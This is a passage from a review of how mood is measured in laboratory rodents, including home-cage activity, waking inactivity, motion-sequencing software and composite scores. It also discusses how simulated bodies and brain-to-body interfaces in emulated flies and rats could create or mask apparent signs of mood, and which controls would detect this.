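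None of the pooled figures comes from home-cage recording, because too few studies had used it. To test whether the quicker methods could replace it, the team treated nighttime recordings from transmitters or cage cameras as the true level of activity and scored the quicker methods against them. The score was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen low-activity animal as less active than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

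In rats that had part of their liver removed, the routine clinical score had a value of 0.48. The value for the open field was 0.91 before the operation, but 0.56 the day after it and 0.50 two days later, when information about the rats' condition would be useful. These estimates are rough, and the interval for 0.56 runs from 0.34 to 0.78. Running-wheel measurements agreed most closely with camera measurements in mice with newly implanted electrodes. Elsewhere, most correlations between methods were low or negligible.

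The time of day also mattered. Among the female mice with new electrodes, 37% of observations from nighttime video were classed as unusually inactive, compared with only 8% from daytime video. A claim that a treatment "reduced activity" therefore means little unless we know where and when the activity was measured, because an open field partly measures how an animal reacts to a strange place and a daytime recording partly measures how well it sleeps.

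### Evidence that reaches beyond illness

Many things besides illness and mood change how much a rodent moves. In the 2026 editorial *Home cage-based phenotyping in rodents*, Lewejohann, Stiedl and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, female mice in heat moved up to 30% more than males, and in the other, the activity of aging mice changed with the weekly cage cleaning. *Towards large scale automated cage monitoring* reports differences between sites that the researchers couldn't explain even after matching conditions as closely as they could. To connect activity with mood, an experiment has to change how an animal feels without making it ill, and preferably without exhausting it.

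In *Running in the wheel*, Häger, Keubler and colleagues (2018) gave mice running wheels, waited two weeks for their running to level off, and then restrained eight of them in tubes for an hour a day for ten days. The restrained mice ran about half as far as before, although their weight and clinical scores hardly changed. An hour a day is too little lost running time to explain the drop. Mice like running enough to learn a task for access to a wheel, so the drop could mean that they had lost interest in something they normally enjoy.

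It could also mean that they were sore or tired. Even small disturbances affected wheel running, and control mice ran less on days when the experimenters only collected droppings. This sensitivity is useful for refining a procedure, but it makes a drop in running better evidence that something disturbed the mice that day than that their mood was low. Pérez-Pérez and colleagues add that wheels make some strains of mice more aggressive or prone to repetitive behavior. DeVallance, Riggs and colleagues (2017) note in *Effect of chronic stress on running wheel activity in mice* that short and long periods of stress have had different effects on activity, so the result for ten days of restraint may not hold for months of poor housing.

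Rats moved less in an open field three days after a forced swim test than three days before it. But they moved about as much as rats that had never swum, so they may have moved less because the arena was no longer new to them rather than because of the swim.

Mice will push heavy weights to leave barren cages, and some mice kept in them spend part of the night lying still with their eyes open. In *Waking inactivity as a welfare indicator in laboratory mice*, MacLellan, Nazal and colleagues (2022) watched 90 females of three strains, housed in either barren cages or large, well-furnished ones. They counted this inactivity as well as repetitive movements, such as mouthing the bars, flipping backward or tracing the same route again and again. The table gives each behavior's share of the scans in which the mouse was visible.

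| Strain | Still but awake, furnished cage | Still but awake, barren cage | Repetitive, furnished cage | Repetitive, barren cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C57BL/6 | 10% | 27% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| BALB/c | 3% | 12% | 2% | 9% |
| DBA/2 | 4% | 5% | 1% | 24% |

The same poor housing made C57BL/6 mice mostly lie still and DBA/2 mice mostly pace and flip. A floor sensor could therefore record less activity from the C57BL/6 mice and more from the DBA/2 mice, and in a mixed cage the two changes might cancel out.

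Repetitive movement is the easier of the two to automate. Moore, Kennedy and Hassan followed an aging mouse colony with floor sensors for 18 months, and Lewejohann and colleagues report that sustained spikes in activity flagged repetitive behavior. A spike could also come from a chase or a fit, so somebody needs to check it on video. (One of the editorial's authors also worked on the three-site study.)

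Lying awake and still is much harder to detect, because a floor sensor records it as rest. An observer has to see the mouse's eyes, so these studies still use people with red lights.

MacLellan and colleagues suspect that this stillness is a sign of a depression-like state. In barren cages, the mice that kept still the most also floated the most in a forced swim test. This is weak support, because a mouse inclined to keep still for any reason will do so in both places. The team lists other explanations, including sickness, boredom, fear and ordinary rest. They tried to isolate the bad kind of stillness by counting only hunched mice, which made the difference between cages clearer in BALB/c mice but not reliably in the other mice.

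In a later experiment, reported in *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*, Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025) moved some female mice from furnished to barren cages and others the opposite way. Over the next three weeks, waking stillness increased more in the mice that had lost their furnishings than in those that had gained them (p = 0.008). However, mice that lost furnishings did not differ significantly from mice that kept them, either during those weeks (p = 0.11) or in the eighth week (p = 0.08).

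Trevarthen and colleagues counted immature neurons in the hippocampus, because some people with depression seem to produce fewer of them. Mice in barren housing had fewer of these cells in the lower (ventral) part, which researchers associate with emotion. But stiller mice had fewer in the upper (dorsal) part, where housing made no overall difference. If a single depressed state explained both findings, we would expect them to occur in the same part of the hippocampus.

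These rates of waking stillness differ too much between studies to set a threshold for identifying a miserable mouse. Trevarthen and colleagues counted a mouse as still only after 15 seconds and recorded stillness in about 2% of scans in barren cages, whereas MacLellan and colleagues required only 3 seconds and recorded it in up to 27%. The order of the strains also reversed, with DBA/2 mice the stillest in the later experiment. Waking stillness is a reasonable sign that one cage is worse than another holding the same kind of mouse. It would be more convincing as a measure of mood if the stillest mice were also pessimistic in a judgment bias test.

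### Letting software divide up the behavior

A tracker that records only the position of a mouse's center misses most of what the mouse does. The behavior researcher Vivek Kumar makes this point in The Scientist's *AI-Powered Tech Enables Continuous Lab Animal Monitoring*, using grooming as the example. Licking a paw, washing the face and licking the body all look the same when only the center is tracked.

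One solution is to train a program to recognize behaviors that people have already named. Such programs need checking, as Lewejohann and colleagues illustrate with a comparison of ways to score grooming. One program agreed well with human scorers on total grooming time but split that time into different bouts. Another overestimated grooming in mice that groomed little, which could hide a real difference between treatments.

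MoSeq (short for Motion Sequencing), developed at Harvard Medical School, analyzes mouse behavior without predefined behavior labels. A depth camera films a mouse from above, and a statistical model finds short, recurring patterns of movement in the recording. The model treats the mouse as in one of a few dozen hidden states at any moment, each of which predicts how its posture will change next. These patterns, called syllables, typically last a fraction of a second. A person watching the clips afterward may recognize one as the start of a rear and another as a left turn.

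Researchers can then compare how often each mouse uses each syllable and in what order. If *n*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times syllable *j* directly follows syllable *i*, the probability of that transition is:

*P*(*j* | *i*) = *n*(*i*, *j*) / (total number of times any syllable follows *i*)

Suppose a mouse rears immediately after 30 of 100 pauses, but after a week of stress it does so after only 10 of 100. The probability that it rears right after a pause has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, even if it travels as far as before. This change might distinguish cautious exploring from relaxed exploring, which no measure of distance could do.

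However, the software can't determine which syllables are pleasant, so researchers have to find out with the same kinds of experiments they would use for calls or play. If they compare dozens of syllables, a few will probably differ by chance. A program trained to recognize stressed mice from their syllables may also be recognizing weak or sleepy ones, and researchers need to test it on mice that weren't in its training data. Most MoSeq recordings so far show a single mouse in a bare arena, so they also include the mouse's reaction to being moved there.

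### Combining several signs into one score

Each of these signs can mislead, so it seems sensible to combine them. Pérez-Pérez and colleagues recommend this and cite work in which adding heart rate to activity improved the grading of procedures. Their consortium also recommends it in *Beyond single metrics* (Refinement Database, 2026), which reports that combined measures detect early distress better than body weight or clinical scores alone.

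To combine signs with different units, a researcher can first convert each one to the same scale:

*z* = (today's value − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

The researcher then reverses the sign of measures where necessary, so that a higher number always means a worse state, and averages the measures. The researcher has to decide which sign to use for total activity, because a C57BL/6 mouse in a poor state may slow down while a DBA/2 mouse speeds up.

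Without the conversion, the most variable sign can dominate the result. Häger and colleagues used a clustering program to sort mice into three levels of severity by their running and body weight, both as percentages of baseline. The levels were divided at 87% and 50% of baseline running, and weight did not affect the divisions, probably because running varied far more than weight did. Some mice that had lost a lot of weight but kept running ended up in the healthiest group.

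Averaging helps because accidental errors tend to cancel out, but only if the signs go wrong independently. If *k* signs each have an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average's error is:

√{[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] / *k*}

With four uncorrelated signs, the error falls to 0.5. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 0.84, about the same as with one and a half independent signs. Adding more equally correlated signs could never bring it below 0.77.

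Suppose a mouse's four signs average 1.2 standard deviations worse than baseline. A researcher who assumes independent errors will calculate that chance alone would produce a change this large about 1.6% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, the correct figure is about 15%.

Home-cage signs of mood are likely to have correlated errors, because many of them depend on moving around. Mueller and colleagues found that their mice's feeding closely followed the activity the floor sensor recorded. A mouse with a sore foot will travel less, run less on its wheel, climb less and visit the food hopper less often, so a composite of these four measures would show a large decline whatever the mouse's mood. Recording for longer wouldn't help, since the sore foot lowers every measurement.

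A researcher can estimate the correlation between signs from day-to-day variation in untreated animals. Treated animals would give a misleading estimate, because a real change in mood would also make their signs move together. Choosing signs that fail for different reasons is better still. For a group of rats, these might be nighttime activity from a floor sensor, 50 kHz calls during tickling and choice of digging material in the affective bias test. A sore foot would affect nighttime activity most and the choice of digging material least. The researcher should also publish the separate signs alongside the total, so that readers can see whether a bad score came from all of them or only from those that depend on how well the rats can move.

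## How a simulated body can create or hide a sign of mood

A sore foot can make a living rat move as if its mood were low. In an emulated rat, programmers would have designed or trained the entire body and the rules that connect it to the brain model. Their choices could make the rat look lively while its brain was in a bad state, or leave it unable to show distress.

### How Eon's fly turns brain activity into movement

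Eon Systems has described its virtual fly of March 2026 in enough detail to show where this could happen. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and roughly 50 million connections. The body has 87 joints, and a physics program calculates how it moves. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
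2. The brain model calculates how that activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few of the brain's output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body. Two pairs control steering, another type controls forward speed and others start grooming. A motor neuron for the mouthparts starts feeding.
4. Controllers turn these commands into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

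A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, of which Eon uses a small selection. Eon compares these to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which can be used to predict a lot about where the car will go without modeling the engine. The brain model influences when the fly walks and in which direction, but separate controllers determine how each leg moves. These controllers come from earlier work and learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's team also chose by hand how strongly each selected neuron's firing affects speed or turning.

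The model largely lacks internal state and hormones, so it has little that could make a hungry fly respond to sugar differently from a full one. Eon acknowledges that the model also leaves out most of the motor system. The fly could not act on fear, for example, because Eon had not yet given its body an escape movement. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate neurons that trigger escape, so the fly could have kept walking toward its food while its brain model was producing a command to flee.

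Eon notes that the 15-millisecond exchange may be too slow for some behaviors. It would probably be too slow for rat calls, since the shortest 50 kHz calls last about 20 milliseconds and can change pitch within that time.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed how little a realistic walk reveals about the brain controlling it. They connected a model of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, so a worm neuron that normally detects smells might receive the angle of a fly's knee. A second artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints.

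The researchers trained only the second network, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs' movements matched recordings of real flies. After training, the body walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs have more motor neurons than the worm has in total. Brunton and colleagues consider the model scientifically meaningless and warn that training the worm's own connections as well would have made the problem worse.

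*The digital sphinx* also argues that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but it does not test this. In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer asks for that comparison, and two point out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. In that case, the worm's wiring would be more relevant than it seems. Either way, a lifelike walk is not evidence that a model has the right brain.

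Critics have applied the same argument to Eon's fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga is quoted as thinking that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He also thinks Eon has not published enough detail to tell whether its model is better than a random one. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agrees that the fly is not a full copy and would prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model." He adds that the company partly wanted to show that such work is exciting and no longer science fiction.

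Turaga is probably right about the walking, since the controllers could already walk before Eon connected a brain to them. A random network would be less likely to make the fly groom in response to dust and feed in response to sugar, because those responses depend on which sensory neurons connect to which output neurons. Similarly, an emulated rat's brain model might determine whether it approaches a playmate, while a trained controller determines how bouncy its movement looks.

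### False liveliness and hidden distress in an emulated rat

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, trained a controller for a simulated rat's body on 842 five-second clips of rats walking, rearing and grooming. *MIMIC-MJX* extends an earlier system called MIMIC. An encoder network compresses the next few moments of a recorded movement into a short code. A decoder network then combines this code with what the body senses to calculate the force at each joint.

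Zhang and colleagues then replaced the encoder with a new network that sent codes to the decoder, and trained it to get the rat out of a bowl-shaped landscape. With the decoder fixed, the rat escaped with a natural-looking gait. When they let the decoder keep learning, the rat escaped equally well but moved jerkily. A network without any imitation training failed to escape. The new network had no information about how rats walk, so the natural gait must have come from the decoder. Most of the decoder's ability to copy unfamiliar movements came from just the first 50 or so clips, about four minutes of recordings.

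Suppose an emulated rat brain sends the codes instead, and weeks of bad housing have put it in a state that would leave a living rat slow and hunched. A decoder trained only on healthy rats will tend to turn those codes into healthy movements. Software that scores posture and gait in the home cage might then score the animal as normal.

The interface could also hide a bad mood by adjusting to it. Engineers often rescale a network's inputs so that they average zero, as Zhang and colleagues did with the body's sensations during training. For a neuron firing at rate *r*, the rescaled signal is:

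*z* = (*r* − average rate) / standard deviation

Suppose a neuron that drives movement normally fires 20 times a second, with a standard deviation of 5, and low mood reduces the rate to 12. If the interface keeps using the old average, *z* falls to (12 − 20) / 5 = −1.6, and the rat slows down. If it keeps updating the average, *z* returns to zero within days and the rat moves as it did before, so its movement no longer shows the low mood. A brief emotion, such as a sudden fright, would still affect the rat's movement, because the average would not have had time to change.

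Distress can also go unseen simply because the body has no way to express it. A simulated rat might have legs but no voice, and a controller that accepts only a speed and a direction. When something frightens the rat, its periaqueductal gray may activate the cells that drive calling, but those cells connect to nothing. Its speed is zero whether it freezes in fear or dozes contentedly, so an observer who could see only the simulated body might be unable to tell these states apart.

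An interface can even reverse a behavior. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested the neurons that make a fly walk backward. These neurons activated leg motor neurons in the model, but the rule that converted their activity into movement could produce only forward steps, so a simulated fly trying to retreat from something would have walked toward it.

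### What simulated rodent bodies can do and feel

Most rat models descend from the virtual rodent in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019), which was built from measurements of laboratory rats. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces an improved version called Rat v2. *Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026) proposes a mouse body with a much richer sense of touch, but this body has not yet been built.

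| Body | What it can move | Where it feels touch |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual rodent | Limbs, spine, neck and tail | Paws |
| Rat in MIMIC-MJX | The same | Paws and skull |
| Rat v2 | Head, limbs, spine and tail | Fingers, palms, toes and heels |
| *Mus siliconus* (proposed) | Muscles of the whole body | Paws, hairy skin and whiskers |

None of these designs includes a larynx, lungs or breathing muscles, so a brain model connected to one of these bodies could not call, and a sensor could not identify its sleep stage from its breathing. The three existing rat bodies also have no touch sensors on the nape or belly, where people tickle rats. In MIMIC-MJX, Zhang and colleagues saved computing time by letting only the rat's paws and skull make contact with the ground, so if the rat rolled over, its back would sink through the ground. Their training method also handles only one animal at a time, and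 they did not model hearing or smell.

Adding touch sensors would not be enough, because somebody also has to decide how they respond. The simplest rule that Oota and colleagues suggest makes the signal proportional to the force above a threshold:

signal = gain × (force − threshold), or zero if the force is below the threshold

If the designer sets the threshold above the force of a stroking finger, the rat will not feel stroking, and its failure to respond would result from that one number. As Oota and colleagues acknowledge, the rule also omits the way real touch receptors adapt to steady pressure and respond to direction. Bhattasali and colleagues describe an earlier simulated mouse body, from 2024, that has muscles and signals from the skin, although its controllers could only make it trot at fixed speeds.

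Bhattasali and colleagues' simulated rat shows how a change in movement can look like a change in mood. A model of spinal cord circuits controls its legs, and a single number between 0 and 1 represents the brain's command. As this number rises, the rat goes from walking to trotting to bounding. When the researchers switched off two types of spinal neuron at a speed where the rat normally trots, it bounded instead. Mice that lack the same neurons also bound. The simulated rat has no model of mood, so it would be wrong to read its bounding as a sign of high spirits.

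### Scrambling the wiring

Researchers can test whether a behavior depends on the brain model by scrambling the model's connections and running it again in the same body. If the behavior survives, it does not depend on the detailed wiring. Minnick and colleagues did this with a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord. They did not train the connection strengths, and they used fixed rules to connect the model to a body. The intact fly reached 95% of 32 odor sources. A fly with scrambled wiring reached 18%, even though each neuron kept the same number of connections. When the researchers replayed the intact fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. They concluded that navigation needs both the real wiring and feedback from the senses.

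The following month, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the model and found a different explanation, reported in *The cyborg fly*. In the original, a hand-written rule slows the legs on the side where the odor is stronger, which turns the fly toward it. The network affects the strength of this rule through one number, calculated from neurons that promote approach or avoidance. Minnick and colleagues call this number "valence," but it describes the pull of an odor, not how the fly feels. Muñoz Arias ran the rebuilt fly with the number each network produced, then with the number fixed at 1.

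| Network | Odor sources reached, network sets the number | Odor sources reached, number fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 of 32 | 23.5 of 32 |
| Scrambled | 6.2 of 32 | 22.9 of 32 |
| Smell-learning cells removed | 2.7 of 32 | 24.8 of 32 |

The damaged networks navigated as well as the intact one once the number was fixed. The intact fly did no better than a random walk with the hand-written rule switched off. Scrambling the wiring had mainly reduced that number, and the navigation came from the rule. The rebuilt fly found fewer sources than the original, but the pattern of results was the same.

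An emulated rat could mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose its builders calculate a single "playfulness" score from brain activity and use it to switch on a ready-made wrestling program. Scrambling the brain will probably lower the score and stop the play, which will seem to confirm that the play comes from realistic brain circuits. Researchers should repeat the test while keeping the signals between brain and body the same. If the rat then plays as well with a scrambled brain as with an intact one, its skill comes from the wrestling program.

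The number of scrambled networks also matters. Muñoz Arias often compared the real network with five scrambled ones and looked for results outside their range. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it would come first or last by chance one time in three. With *n* scrambled networks, the probability is:

2 / (*n* + 1)

Reducing this to 5% takes 39 scrambled networks. Muñoz Arias therefore treats a single such result as only an indication and looks for agreement across different kinds of scrambling and two different flies.

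What researchers can rule out depends on how thoroughly they scramble the wiring. After complete scrambling in Muñoz Arias's models, sugar no longer activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts. Sugar still activated it when connections moved only between cells of the same type. Feeding therefore depends on which cell types connect, but not on the exact partners within each type. For a mood measure in a rodent, the milder scrambling would be a much harder test, since it leaves the broad plan of the brain intact.

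### Changing the brain or the interface

A second control puts a different brain in the same body. If a worm's wiring produces the same lively walk, the walk is not evidence about the rat's brain. The comparison is fair only if both brains get equal training and an equally flexible interface with the body. If the worm's wiring fails, then not every network can produce the walk, but a model with the wrong rat circuits still might.

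Simulating the brain of another individual of the same species tests whether a result depends on one particular scan. Muñoz Arias simulated the wiring of a female and a male fly. Both models responded to sugar and resisted a push on a leg joint, but only the male model signaled take-off when a dark disc loomed toward it. One animal of each sex is too few to attribute this difference to sex. Some other differences came from gaps in the data. The female model could steer by sight only to the right, probably because much of its left visual system lacks cell-type labels. An emulated rat might fail to show fear because of a flaw in its scan.

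The third control keeps the brain the same and changes the interface. Muñoz Arias swapped the simulated muscles for motors and other devices. The leg's resistance to a push persisted in 39 of 40 variations across the two flies, so it does not depend on one kind of muscle. But the female model walked at 11.1 millimeters per second with one simple device and at 4.6 with a pair of realistic muscles. Measured activity would have dropped by almost 60% with no change to the brain.

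Bhattasali and colleagues similarly compared four ways of turning a spinal circuit's signals into force in a simulated rat body. When the signals set the target angle of each joint, the paws moved in sharp arcs and touched the ground briefly. With pairs of opposing, muscle-like springs, the steps were rounder and the rat followed its target speed more closely. They kept the rhythm-generating circuit fixed but retrained the parts around it for each version, so the comparison did not completely isolate the effect of how the signals were turned into force.

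If a supposed sign of mood appears with one reasonable interface and disappears with another, it should not count as evidence about the brain. A sign that appears with every interface tested is more convincing, but the interfaces may share a flaw. For example, four controllers trained on the same healthy rats could all add the same false liveliness to the emulated animal's movements. It would help to finish training the interface before changing the brain's state, so that the interface cannot learn to compensate for the change.

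### Comparing the emulation with its donor

The first three controls can show that a behavior comes from the brain model, but the model may still be wrong. To test it, researchers need recordings of the brain activity, calls and movements of the donor, the animal whose brain they scanned, made before the scan. They could then put the emulation in the same situations and compare. If the emulation calls when tickled but the activity leading to the call differs from the donor's, the model is producing the right behavior through the wrong process.

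Similar behavior alone would be weak evidence. Merel and colleagues found that their virtual rodent galloped with the same stride frequency as real rats, although its artificial network was trained only to complete tasks, without data on how rats move. Similar brain activity is not enough either. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to make the same virtual body imitate recorded rats. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team compared activity in these networks with recordings from the rats' motor cortex and striatum, two regions involved in movement. Bhattasali and colleagues report that the networks predicted brain activity, yet the networks contained none of the rat's wiring. Any system that moves the same body in the same way may develop some of the same activity patterns.

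Recordings of a donor animal walking around would do little to validate a mood measure. The recordings need to cover states that differ in valence, such as being tickled and recovering from an illness, and brain regions that affect mood as well as movement. Researchers should also set some recordings aside while building the model and check whether it predicts them. They have to plan all this early, because they can't record from the animal once it is dead and its brain has been sliced for scanning.

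## Deciding which measures would work in an emulated rat

Nobody has built an emulated rat in which to test these measures. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wrote in December 2025 that no validated working model existed of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from living rodents, fly models and simulated bodies, and the first emulation may prove some of them wrong.

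Three questions help to sort the measures:

1. Does the sign arise in circuits that the emulation contains? A model without acetylcholine, for example, lacks the usual trigger for 22 kHz calls.
2. Does reading the sign pass through an engineered interface? If programmers wrote or trained any step between the brain and the sign, the sign partly reflects their choices.
3. Can the sign be absent for reasons other than the mood it tracks? If so, its absence is weak evidence, however reliable its presence may be.

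| Measure | Circuits it needs | Engineered steps | Other reasons for its absence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, read as sound | Acetylcholine and dopamine systems, midbrain, brainstem | Larynx and lungs, or a program that replaces them | No working voice, fear, no company | Weak |
| Calls, read in the midbrain | Acetylcholine and dopamine systems, midbrain | None on the way out | Fear, no company | Best for brief emotions |
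| Response to tickling | Touch pathways, midbrain, reward circuits | Skin and hand | Numb skin, wariness, a quiet donor | Good once the body has skin |
| Play | Juvenile brain, touch pathways, midbrain | Body, partner and timing | Adult donor, poor partner | Leave until last |
| Changes in sleep | Sleep pressure, body clock, chemical modulation | None if the model generates its own sleep | Sleep that follows a fixed schedule | Best for following mood over days, but hard to interpret |
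| Home-cage activity | Movement circuits, body clock | Whole body and world | Nothing to do, weak simulated muscles | Use to detect faults |

Reading a sign of mood directly from the brain model avoids relying on the simulated body to express it. The reading would still depend on the body's simulated senses, because the rat would perceive its world through whatever skin, ears and nose programmers had given it.

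The ranking would be different for a mouse. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) judges that a coarse-grained model of the mouse brain is feasible within five years. Sleep would probably be the best measure in such a model, because mice seldom play-fight and their ultrasonic calls don't divide neatly into those that indicate good moods and those that indicate bad ones. Coarse graining could remove the circuits a measure depends on. If one unit in the model stood for a thousand neurons, it might merge the cells for distress squeaks with those for courtship calls.

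### Where to read a call

Researchers could read an emulated rat's calls from simulated sound, from the commands to its muscles or from activity in the periaqueductal gray.

If the emulated rat produced simulated sound, existing software could detect its calls, and researchers could interpret them using the usual rules about pitch and length. But someone would first have to build a simulated larynx and lungs, which current simulated rats lack. An easier option is a decoder, a program trained on the donor's recordings to turn brain activity directly into calls. Even if the decoder worked well for the donor, it might not work for the emulation.

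Suppose the donor's call-triggering neurons fired 5 times a second at rest and 40 times a second just before a call, and the decoder learned to produce a call whenever the rate passed 20. In the emulation, synapses that are slightly too weak lower these rates to 2 and 16. The neurons still fire eight times as fast when the rat should call as they do at rest, but the decoder never produces a call. The decoder also can't reliably produce a kind of call that was missing from its training data. If the donor was content throughout the recordings, the decoder may turn the activity behind a 22 kHz call into silence or, worse, into a 50 kHz call.

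If programmers adjusted the decoder until the rat called when tickled, its calls during tickling would show only that the adjustment had worked. They would do better to set the decoder's scale from the neurons' resting rates and leave it fixed before trying tickling.

Researchers who read the commands to the muscles don't need to simulate a larynx, but the commands to the larynx are only part of what produces a call. Veerakumar and colleagues explain that the motor neurons for the larynx are in the brainstem, while those for the abdominal muscles that push out the air are in the spinal cord at chest level. A scan of the brain alone would miss the abdominal motor neurons, so researchers might not be able to tell a call from a silent closing of the larynx.

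The nucleus retroambiguus sends commands to both sets of motor neurons, so it may be a better place to look. Ziobro and colleagues found evidence of three groups of cells there in mice: one active during squeaks, one during ultrasonic calls and one during both. Their experiment doesn't show whether rats also use separate cells for 22 kHz and 50 kHz calls. How fast the cells fire may matter too. In an earlier experiment that Ziobro and colleagues describe, slow stimulation of one type of cell produced squeak-like sounds and fast stimulation produced ultrasonic ones. In an emulation, the right cells could fire at the wrong rate, because a connectome does not give the strength of each synapse.

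Activity in the periaqueductal gray could be measured in an emulated rat without simulating its voice. Xiao, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Nested circuits mediate the decision to vocalize*, describe certain neurons there as an obligatory gate for ultrasonic calls in mice. *Whole-Brain Mapping of Neuronal Activity Associated with Vocal Socialization Behaviors* reports a correlation of 0.83 between activity in part of this region and the number of calls a mouse made (p = 0.020). If the researchers used the standard test, that p-value implies only about seven mice, and the 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.97. Rats may depend less on these neurons to call. After Gloveli and colleagues silenced the region with muscimol, vigorous belly tickling still produced some calls, although the drug may have missed some of the neurons.

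A midbrain readout loses detail about the calls. *Hidden in plain sound*, a review of mouse squeaks, explains that neurons in the periaqueductal gray turn calling on and off but have little effect on the structure of the calls. Michael and colleagues cite an experiment in which destroying one type of neuron in the preoptic area changed the sound of male mice's courtship calls but not the number. A researcher who counted calls from midbrain activity would probably miss such a change.

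The periaqueductal gray also helps to control defensive and sexual behavior and to regulate pain, itch and the urge to cough, according to *The integrated brain network that controls respiration*. *Uncovering the neural control of laryngeal activity and subglottic pressure* reports that the periaqueductal gray's columns coordinate different responses to stress. A rise in the region's total activity could therefore have many causes. Researchers would need to pick out the neurons that connect to the nucleus retroambiguus and use the donor's recordings to check that these neurons become active before calls.

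A rat may not be calm even if its call neurons are quiet. Xiao and colleagues studied neurons in the amygdala that inhibit the call neurons in mice. The smell of a fox made mice call less to an unfamiliar female, and the amygdala neurons responded more strongly to this smell than to a plastic toy or another mouse's bedding. They were also very active during fights, especially in the mouse under attack. If rats have the same circuit, reading it could show whether a rat is silent because it is afraid or because it has no reason to call. A small rise in activity would be weak evidence of fear, since even the toy caused one.

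The best plan is to record sound, muscle commands and midbrain activity together, with the identified midbrain neurons as the main measure. If those neurons become active but no sound follows, the problem lies between the midbrain and the simulated voice.

### Tickling needs skin and a believable hand

The skin of Bhattasali and colleagues' simulated rat is purely visual and has no effect on the physics, so a hand could rub the rat's nape without sending any touch signal to its brain. To call normally when stroked, an emulated rat would need skin that senses touch. It would also need the spinal tracts that carry fine touch, because living rats call less when stroked if those tracts are cut.

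Programmers could skip the skin and feed activity directly into the touch neurons, but they would have to decide what pattern of activity amounts to a tickle. Gloveli and colleagues' recordings from the periaqueductal gray offer a way to check the result. They calculated how strongly each neuron responded as:

response = (rate during touch − baseline rate) / (rate during touch + baseline rate)

The median size of the response, whether neurons sped up or slowed down, was 0.24 for gentle touch on the back, 0.25 for tickling the back and 0.41 for tickling the belly. For a neuron that speeds up, these values correspond to firing at about 1.6, 1.7 and 2.4 times its baseline rate. If an emulated rat's neurons responded equally to gentle touch and belly tickling, they would probably be detecting contact rather than tickling.

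The simulated hand must also behave realistically. *Crying With Laughter* notes that the tickling method that produced the most calls in early comparisons involved pinning the rat four to six times in 15 seconds. Simulating this would require realistic forces between the hand and the rat along the whole body. The rat's response also depends on memory, since rats take several days to learn to like the hand. If the scan or the model loses those memories, the emulation may be as wary as a rat on its first day, whatever its mood.

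Stroking would be easier to simulate because the rat stays in one position. In *Post-weaning stroking stimuli induce affiliative behavior toward humans*, female rats averaged 371 calls during stroking, while males in an earlier experiment by the same team averaged 69. The researchers warn against comparing the two experiments directly, but with averages this different, it would be better to compare an emulated rat with its own donor than with either average.

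If the emulated rat's body has touch-sensitive skin and the donor rat liked being tickled, a strong response to tickling would be good evidence of a pleasant moment. The test isn't worth trying on a body without touch-sensitive skin.

### Play needs a partner, a young brain and fast feedback

An emulated rat's play score would depend partly on its partner. For instance, a scripted partner that never attacked would never pin it. A second emulation would be a more realistic partner, but a fault in either rat could then reduce play in both.

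Measuring play would require a brain from a juvenile, since adults play so little. A rat scanned at 35 days old would stay that age unless the model also included development. A fixed age would help researchers, who would no longer have to separate a fall in mood from the normal decline in play as rats grow up. The donor would also need enough experience of play before the scan. Liu and colleagues suggest that responding to a playmate, unlike responding to tickling, may require a full experience of play early in life.

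Wrestling also depends on fast feedback. If brain and body exchanged information every 15 milliseconds, as in Eon's fly, one rat's move could take up to 15 milliseconds to reach the other's brain, and the reply could take another 15 to come back. In those 30 milliseconds, a snout moving at half a meter per second travels 1.5 centimeters, which could be enough to miss the other rat's nape. The rats might therefore play badly or give up even when they are in a good mood.

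An emulated rat may not need a modeled cortex to play, but low play in an emulation has so many possible causes that play should be the last of these measures to rely on.

### Sleep is easy to read but hard to generate

Sleep is the one sign that would be much easier to read in an emulated rat than in a living one. A program could add up the activity of the model's neurons to produce a simulated EEG, or check whether the neurons were pausing and firing together, as they do during slow waves. Neither method requires surgery or relies on signals that pass through the simulated body, which could distort them.

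Realistic sleep would be difficult to emulate. When a rat sleeps, and which stage it enters, depends largely on sleep pressure (the need for sleep that builds up during waking), the body clock and chemicals that shift the brain between states. Most models leave out the effects of these chemicals, so an emulation built the same way might never change state. An emulation of the brain alone would also lack the stress hormone corticosterone, which the adrenal glands produce.

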